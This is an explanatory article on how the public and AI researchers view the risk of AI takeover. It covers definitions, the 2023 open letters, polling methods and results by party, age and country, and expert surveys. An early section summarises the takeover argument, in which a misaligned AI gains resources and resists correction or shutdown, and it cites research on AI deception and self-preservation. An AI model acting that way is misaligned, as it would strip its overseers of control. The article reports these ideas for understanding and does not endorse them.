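# What the public and elites think of AI takeover risk, and how people react to frank talk about it

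## What is an AI takeover, and how is opinion about it measured?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, worried that machines might escape human control, but for decades most people met the idea only in science fiction. Since 2014, well-known scientists and businesspeople have publicly warned of a takeover, and in 2023 the heads of leading AI companies joined them. Pollsters now ask the public how likely a takeover is, and researchers run experiments on how people react to the warnings.

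### Takeover and its neighbours

Official documents mostly use the phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who use the phrase usually mean a takeover by capable systems with the wrong goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively give control away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, quoted at length in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, think people could lose control gradually, as machines replace them in the economy and in decision-making without any system ever seizing power. This is a borderline case of takeover.

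Extinction is a different outcome from AI takeover, though the two overlap. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. People could live on in that condition. Extinction would entail disenfranchisement, and disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because the people who care whether humanity continues would no longer be making the decisions. But humanity could also die out without a takeover, for example if a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus. Poll questions about extinction alone therefore leave out takeovers that people survive and include some catastrophes that are not takeovers.

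The terrorist group's virus is a case of misuse, in which a person does harm with AI's help. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, distinguishes misuse from loss of control, as did the organisers of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A junta that used AI to seize a country would also be misusing it, but Bales does not count that as AI takeover because humans would hold the power.

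AI could cause mass unemployment without disobeying anyone, since employers could replace millions of workers with systems that do exactly as they are told. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, asked 2,000 Americans about unemployment and AI failure separately. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that technological unemployment would affect large numbers of people in the United States, and a 55% chance that a critical AI system failure would. If the researchers had instead asked whether AI "threatens our future", some respondents might have been thinking of unemployment and others of extinction.

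Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Philosophers tend to define it by what humanity would lose; Toby Ord, whom Hadshar quotes, writes of "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Such an estimate is unclear unless the person specifies what counts as doom and by what date it might happen. Even for extinction alone, a collection cited by the research organisation Rethink Priorities has estimates ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the takeover argument.

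### The argument that respondents are judging

Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, and some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods. Developers cannot yet make sure that training gives a system the goals they intended. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a wrong goal has a reason to acquire them and to resist correction. If such systems become capable and widespread enough, they could take control from humans, who might never regain it.

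The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out this argument at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Critics dispute every step. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has dismissed the threat as ridiculous, and Bales himself guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. Experiments have not settled the matter. Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive" in 2023. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025. Nobody can therefore mark a survey respondent's estimate right or wrong, and answers as far apart as 1% and 50% both have some expert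 support.

### How the warnings became public

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reported that the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat". It included a calmer view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who expected humans to stay in charge for a good while.

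Two public appeals followed in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. A week later, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the institute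 he founded. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, and the total later passed 31,000.

The letter lists four fears: machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. A signature does not show which of these led someone to sign.

The second appeal was far narrower. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that the world should treat reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed,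 along with a US congressman, professors at Chinese universities, Bill Gates, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

One sentence was enough because the organisers mainly wanted to make the subject easier to talk about. They thought experts found it hard to voice their most serious concerns, and wanted them to know how many others shared those concerns. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expresses the hope of moving the risk into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also told the Australian broadcaster ABC in writing that the wider public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world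 warns risk of extinction from AI*). Because the statement was so short, signatories did not commit themselves to a probability, a date, an account of how extinction would happen or a particular law. The sentence also doesn't mention takeover, so a person worried only about engineered viruses could sign it in good conscience.

The signatories were mostly elites, here meaning people with unusual knowledge of AI or power over it: AI researchers, company leaders, legislators and officials. Few members of the public can check whether a training method gives a system the goals its developers intended, but they can notice who is worried and whether the experts agree. Elites also decide what companies build and which laws pass, so their estimates would matter even if voters never heard them, and legislators in turn read polls. Company leaders know the systems well but also profit when people believe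 the systems are powerful, which makes their warnings hard to judge. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. When pollsters put the statement to the public, more people agreed than disagreed. In September 2026, warnings from company insiders again reached a mass audience.

### Four ways to study opinion

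Evidence about how people react comes from polls, framing experiments, message tests and before-and-after surveys. To see how these methods differ, suppose a state legislature is debating a bill that would require companies to get a licence before training the most powerful AI systems. A research group wants to know what the state's adults think about AI takeover, and whether warnings about it increase support for the bill.

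The group first polls 1,000 adults chosen at random, and 40% of them say that an AI takeover this century is likely. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, and the margin of error measures this variation. Here it is about 3 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 37% to 43%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true share in about 19 samples out of 20. The margin doesn't account for other sources of error, such as people refusing to take part or taking "takeover" to mean a corporate merger.

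The form of a question can also have a large effect on the answers. In an early survey, Rethink Priorities offered a set of verbal options and estimated that 66% of US adults would call extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June 2023 it asked for a percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and the average answer was 26%. A minority with very high answers pulled that average up. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Public opinion had not changed that much between the two surveys, so most of the gap probably comes from the way Rethink Priorities asked the question.

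Suppose the group had instead posted its question on a website, and 20,000 people had answered. That sample would be self-selected, meaning that people chose to take part, and they would probably care more about AI than their neighbours do. The usual formula would give a margin of error below one point, but the result could still be very wrong. Open letters have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures under its 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but that count doesn't measure what share of the public agrees.

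Many published surveys fall somewhere in between. Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific, an online pool whose members sign up for studies, and used a statistical model to adjust 2,407 usable responses to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education, party and place. This kind of adjustment can correct for having too few older people, for example, but not for differences that nobody measured. The organisation did check one likely source of bias, how often people use the internet, and found that it had little effect.

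A poll can also measure an issue's salience, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people name as important. Before mentioning AI, the group in the invented state asks the 1,000 adults it polls to name the state's biggest problem, and ten of them (1%) say AI. This is consistent with 40% thinking a takeover likely, because people can believe in a danger and rarely think about it.

The poll can't establish whether warnings change anyone's mind. Adults who have heard takeover warnings may favour the licensing bill more than others do, but perhaps they follow politics closely and already liked regulation. A framing experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who reads what. The group recruits 2,000 adults, and a computer randomly assigns half to read a warning about takeover and half, the control group, to read an article of equal length about gardening. Random assignment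 makes the two halves alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so if their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the article caused the difference. Afterwards, 58% of those who read the warning support the bill, against 52% of the control group. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, wider than the margin on either figure alone because both contain chance error. With 500 people in each half, the margin would be about 6 points, and the group could not distinguish the effect from chance.

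GovAI's researchers used this design to study attitudes to a military AI race between the United States and China. They compared a control group with people who saw a nationalist framing, a framing about the risks of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. They also checked that the share of people who gave no answer was about the same in every group (12% to 14%), because a text that discouraged sceptics from answering would have biased the comparison.

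A framing experiment can show whether a framing changes people's answers even when the participants are volunteers, though the effect might be larger or smaller in the general population. It is harder to tell whether the effect would occur outside the experiment, because participants read what the researchers give them and usually answer minutes later. At home, they might have skipped the article, or heard a rebuttal the next day and forgotten both by the end of the month.

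The bill's supporters commission a message test, which compares people's reactions to several candidate messages, to decide what to put in their advertisements. Voters see one script about takeover, one about jobs and one about children. 64% call the children's script convincing, compared with 55% for the takeover script. Those ratings alone are weak evidence of persuasion, because a voter who already supports the bill may find every script convincing. A stronger test would assign the scripts at random, give some voters no script, and compare support for the bill itself, which would also make it a framing experiment. Even then, the test would use only one script for each theme. If the takeover script is clumsy and the children's script is polished, the results mostly reflect the quality of the writing. The sponsor can also choose which results to publish.

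Now a well-known engineer resigns from an AI company and warns of takeover on television. The group repeats its poll with 1,000 new respondents, and the share who think a takeover is likely has risen from 40% to 46%, more than sampling error would readily explain. Unlike an experiment with a gardening article, this before-and-after survey measures opinion in ordinary life, after people have heard the news and argued about it with their families. But the group cannot say that the engineer caused the rise. A hospital's AI system may have failed in the same month, or a popular film may have come out, and the group cannot observe what people would have thought if the engineer had kept quiet.

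Rethink Priorities happened to survey US adults in mid-April and early June 2023, before and after the Center for AI Safety's statement. The share who said they did not worry at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April one, where 50% would mean no change. The shift may not reflect any real change in opinion. The pause letter had also been in the news since late March, so even the April respondents could already have heard the first of that spring's warnings.

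## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how firmly?

In the spring of 2026, 45% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov draws its samples from an online panel of volunteers. Since 2023 it has repeatedly asked US adults how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

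On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) first asked adults how concerned they were that AI could end humanity. Of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. The total fell to 43% on 20 November (YouGov, 2023) and to 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults taken between 27 November and 3 December 2024, as the trade publication MarketingProfs reported. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% on 27–30 June (YouGov, 2025), and to 45% between 31 March and 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

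Concern has risen nine points since December 2024 but not at all since April 2023, so campaigners and sceptics can each choose a starting date that supports their case. The later polls have about 1,100 respondents each and a margin of error near 4 points, so the dip and recovery are probably real, but the difference between 43% and 45% could easily be chance. The larger change since late 2023 is in the share of people who say they are not concerned, which fell from 47% to 38%. Most of that fall was matched by a rise in "not sure" answers, from 11% to 18%.

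### The party gap

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

A broader question has produced a similar split between the parties. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks how many people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The national share was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026, but Democrats rose from 46% to 56% while Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. The shifts were largest among liberal Democrats, who rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, who fell by 14 points. As late as 2025 the parties were about level, at 51% and 50%. The June survey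 came before warnings from company insiders spread in September, so those warnings can't have caused the split.

Pew found conservatives growing more relaxed about AI in daily life, while YouGov's polls found that their concern about extinction barely changed. Conservatives may see the two as separate issues, though the pollsters also define their groups differently.

Neither pollster shows why the groups diverged. President Trump backs fast AI development, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* noted, and some people may simply be taking sides for or against him. If so, a change of president could undo part of the shift. Some people who were already worried about AI and called themselves moderates in 2023 may also have started calling themselves liberals.

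The gap between Democrats and Republicans appears wider on some questions than others. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey from the same week in which views did not closely follow party.

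The gap reverses when surveys ask people to choose among causes of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes from a list, and 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. The reason is probably climate change, which 56% of Democrats picked, compared with only 12% of Republicans. A Democrat who picks climate change and nuclear war has only one choice left. When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked for the single most likely cause, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Because respondents can pick only a few causes, these questions can't show which party fears AI more.

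### How the wording changes the answer

The highest recent national figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It reports that 38% of Americans are very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Far fewer people call extinction likely. About a quarter of voters did so in a poll by the magazine The Argument, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The table lists US results from five polls, from the loosest question to the strictest.

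| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026, registered voters | 27% |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
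| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

Some of the 28-point difference between Quinnipiac and YouGov comes from the wording of the questions. It is easier to agree that a danger "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end, and people can survive a threat. Another part comes from the answer options. YouGov offers "not sure", which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding YouGov's undecided respondents raises its figure from 45% to 54%. Quinnipiac also uses live interviewers who call random phone numbers, while YouGov uses web forms, and Quinnipiac published its survey after weeks of alarming news. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed, so the two figures do not show that concern rose by 28 points between spring and autumn.

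The 73% also doesn't measure how many people fear a takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. CBS also found more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own.

Two YouGov polls in April 2023 each found 46% of respondents very or somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity, although the second changed the questions around that one. Critics had complained that the first poll, on 3 April, led people towards a gloomy answer. Just before the extinction question, it had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to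 the end. The new poll began with the chances of humanity ending from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In that poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

That is good evidence that the order of the questions did not create the result. It is weaker evidence that 46% of Americans had a considered fear of AI, because respondents were concerned about many other threats too. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and a quarter about an alien invasion. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats.

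People's answers to the poll were also inconsistent. Before YouGov named any causes, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. The second figure should not be larger, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. YouGov put this down to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a general one that includes it. Naming AI as a cause probably raises reported concern in a similar way.

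The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a respondent who chooses it might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought of it keeps them anxious. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably tick "very concerned". When Rethink Priorities asked instead how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, it estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all.

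Asking whether extinction is "likely" removes some of the ambiguity, but answers depend a good deal on the deadline. In April 2023, 44% of YouGov's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity at some point. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked about specific deadlines and estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The two surveys labeled their answer scales slightly differently, which may explain some of the drop. For comparison, 18% of YouGov's respondents thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years from any cause.

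The mildest poll questions are only about whether a risk exists. In August 2023, YouGov asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, and 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed it could, according to *Poll* (2023), a news item from the radio station WIOD. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as at least moderate. That figure is the sum of the relevant categories in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

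Questions about the most likely cause of extinction measure how people rank AI against other dangers. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 30% chance will choose nuclear war, as 42% of respondents did in Rethink Priorities' poll. AI came last in that poll at 4%, behind pandemics at 8%, but this doesn't mean that only 4% of Americans take the danger seriously. Ranking does expose answers that people give only because someone asked. Alien invasion fell from 25% on YouGov's "concerned" question in 2023 to 2% on its list of likely causes in 2025, while AI fell by about two-thirds, from 46% to 16%.

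Wording sometimes matters less than this. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the open letter's warning, and 60% with the warning followed by critics' objections. Rethink Priorities found 51% support using a more neutral version. Perhaps people find it easier to say whether they want companies to slow down than to estimate the odds of extinction.

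### Britain, the Netherlands and Russia

Pollsters can avoid suggesting AI to people by asking an open-ended question. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the replies into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. After weighting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI or robots. Climate change was the most common answer (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids, solar flares or other events in space (a quarter).

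British respondents choose AI more often when they see it on a list than when they have to name causes themselves. In 2023 YouGov gave them a list and let them pick up to three causes, and about 17% picked AI. Most respondents seem to have picked only two, so if anything the list should have produced lower figures, as it did for climate change (38%). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out because they are afraid of looking silly.

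In a US poll in April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. People who hide an embarrassing opinion may still say that others hold it, so guesses well above the share who report holding it would hint at concealment. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% said they held the view themselves. The gap is consistent with a little concealment, but also with people being bad at guessing percentages, and Rethink Priorities did not claim to know which explained it.

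The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, had earlier used the blank-space method in the United States and the Netherlands, where about 7% and 11% of respondents, respectively, included AI. These figures, like the British one, predate 2025 and are weak evidence of current opinion. YouGov's British arm reported rising worry in September 2026 in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

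The most recent survey from outside the West is Russian. Between 3 and 6 November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears of AI getting out of human control were justified or exaggerated. According to the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified. These add up to 59%, though the newspaper's text gives "more than 60%". Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to say.

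This question is closer to takeover than any of the American ones above, because it is about control and not extinction. It is also easier to agree with, since a respondent can call other people's fears justified without sharing them or thinking that loss of control is likely. The gap between 59% and 45% therefore doesn't show that Russians are more worried than Americans. These surveys also don't measure opinion in China or India, where more than a third of the world's people live.

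### Age, sex and use of AI

In the United States, younger adults have been more likely to expect extinction from AI. In April 2023, 60% of those under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about it, against 30% of those 65 and older, a gap too wide to be chance in a poll of 1,000. From the August 2025 list, 21% of the youngest group and 11% of the oldest picked AI. Part of the explanation is that young people were also much more concerned about humanity ending from any cause (62% against 29% in the 2023 poll).

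The Russian survey has the opposite pattern. The share who thought fears of losing control were justified rose with each age group, from 49% of people aged 18 to 29 to 68% of those over 60. Perhaps older Russians fear AI more than younger ones, but respondents may also have been judging whether a new technology deserves suspicion. On questions like that, older Americans are at least as worried as young ones. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March 2026 about concern with AI in general, without mentioning extinction, 82% of baby boomers and 78% of the generation born since 1997 were very or somewhat concerned.

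Sex seems to matter for general concern about AI but hardly at all for views on extinction. In the March survey, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. On YouGov's list of causes of extinction, 17% of women and 16% of men picked AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, found that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern about AI. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits that noticeably helped predict concern, and neither helped much.

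In a 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone. Familiarity with AI may not be the cause, since age could explain both differences. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood very well what AI is, compared with 5% of those 65 and older. In the 2023 poll, concern about nuclear weapons varied with neither age nor AI use, as one would expect if heavy users were mostly just young.

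In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about an unnamed technology ending the human race, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, about the same as the 41% of all Americans.

### Likely, but not a priority

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

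Of the 27% of voters who expect extinction, all but about 2 points (25% of voters) don't make AI a priority. So roughly 7% of those who expect extinction make AI a priority, compared with between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73% of voters (about 4% of all voters). Given the rounding, the two rates are practically the same, so voters who think AI is likely to kill everyone are hardly more inclined than other voters to call it a top issue. Most of the people who do call it one don't think extinction is likely, and presumably have jobs or something else in mind.

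Two places is a short list, of course, but one would expect a belief in human extinction to make more difference than this.

One obvious explanation is that many people have never thought about the question before a pollster asks it, so they choose an answer that sounds sensible. A Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025 suggests how loosely people use the word "likely". A majority thought AI would destroy humanity one day, according to the headline in Android Central (2025), yet 61% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since the two groups add up to more than 100%, at least one American in ten must have accepted both statements. Both could be true, since a machine less intelligent than humans could start a nuclear war, but more probably many respondents judged each statement without considering the other.

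YouGov's steady results do not refute this, because the national average would stay steady from poll to poll even if people answered almost at random. To find out how many hold a firm opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same people again after a few months and see who gives the same answer.

Still, the answers are not random. In Rethink Priorities' poll, people who gave a higher chance of extinction within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause on AI research, and they worried more in daily life. Beliefs made up on the spot would probably not match people's other opinions in this way, though a general dislike of AI could also explain the pattern.

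The link with support for a pause also counts against fatalism, the idea that people ignore the danger because they think nobody can stop it, since a true fatalist would have no reason to want a pause. Americans as a whole do not seem resigned either. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Even if the 14% who did not support standards all belonged to the 27% who expect extinction, nearly half of that 27% would still want them. This evidence does not rule out a narrower fatalism, in which voters believe a law would work but doubt that any candidate will pass one, and so have little reason to vote on the issue.

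Few people seem to be leaving the problem to authorities they trust. In March 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and Quinnipiac's survey that month found little trust in the companies' leaders. Some voters may assume that scientists or a future government will step in before it is too late, but no poll cited here covers this.

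Distance in time explains more. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, more than half of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years did not think it that likely within ten. They saw it as a problem for 2033 or later, which would make it less pressing than expenses like rent. Distance can't be the full explanation, because a minority expected extinction soon and AI has advanced a long way since 2023. The Argument's 27% might expect the danger much sooner, and Jain gives no time frame for their answers.

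Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their lives. Rethink Priorities' data support him. Expecting more harm than good from AI predicted daily worry better than expecting extinction did, and the researchers suspected that people can picture losing a job much more easily than the end of humanity. People may also feel that they can do something about a lost job. Jain's poll offers weaker evidence. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. However, manufacturing had been losing jobs long before AI, and voters may have been thinking of that.

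If Jain is right, salience could rise very quickly. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer once the court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that the equivalent event for AI would be a crisis.

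## What do AI researchers, company leaders and officials think?

In the autumn of 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals and conference proceedings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied. One question was how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard study that adapted the question. The question covers existential risk from AI in general, not only takeover.

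A few high answers can make the mean three times the median. If ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 76%, the median, or middle of the ordered list, is 5%. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%, and the two highest answers contribute 116 of those 160 points. If the highest answer rose from 76% to 96%, the mean would rise to 18% and the median would stay at 5%. A journalist could truthfully report either 5% or 16% as the group's average view, although eight of the ten gave neither answer.

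In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Of the respondents who were pessimistic on balance, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. This time, the median answer to the extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

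The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change, because the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more. If slightly fewer than half had done so, the median would have been below 10%, and perhaps still 5%.

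Half of the researchers gave answers between 1% and 25%, a quarter answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this to mean that outsiders cannot defer to the field as they would to an expert consensus. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same policy as a 17% chance, which is to reduce the risk a great deal. That reply is persuasive for anyone who accepts 2%, but less so for the researchers who answered zero or close to it.

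People who cite the survey often mention only extinction, though the question also covered futures in which people survive without power. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headline writers made the same omission with the previous round, announcing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

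A more serious weakness is that about nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. It sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the 2023 round the response rate was 15%, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. If everyone who did not answer the extinction question would have given less than 10%, the share giving 10% or more would be about 4% instead of 51%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it would be 96%. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell from the answers alone how far off the 51% is. Katja Grace, who has led every round, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, partly because the write-up of the 2022 round was too terse.

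The bias could also run in the opposite direction. AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it uses. The survey team therefore thinks researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented.

Researchers are as sensitive to wording as the public. Asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 estimate and 19 years earlier than the 2016 estimate. Asked when it will be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. The two outcomes are nearly the same, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers about extinction deserve at least as much caution, because extinction is harder to imagine than either outcome.

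### Extinction is rarely researchers' main worry

AI Impacts also asked which scenarios over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information such as deepfakes came first, at 83% of respondents, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 77%. Powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario closest to takeover, was much lower, at 46%.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them name their worries in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam calls it the largest international survey of the profession. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Karanam presents the survey as a corrective to headlines about doom, and it does show that few researchers see existential risk as their main worry. That is consistent with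 the 10% median, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still think more often about deepfakes. Voters in The Argument's poll showed much the same pattern.

Researchers answered two smaller polls after the warnings of September 2026. Between 1 and 9 October, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. With so few respondents, chance alone could put each figure off by about ten points.

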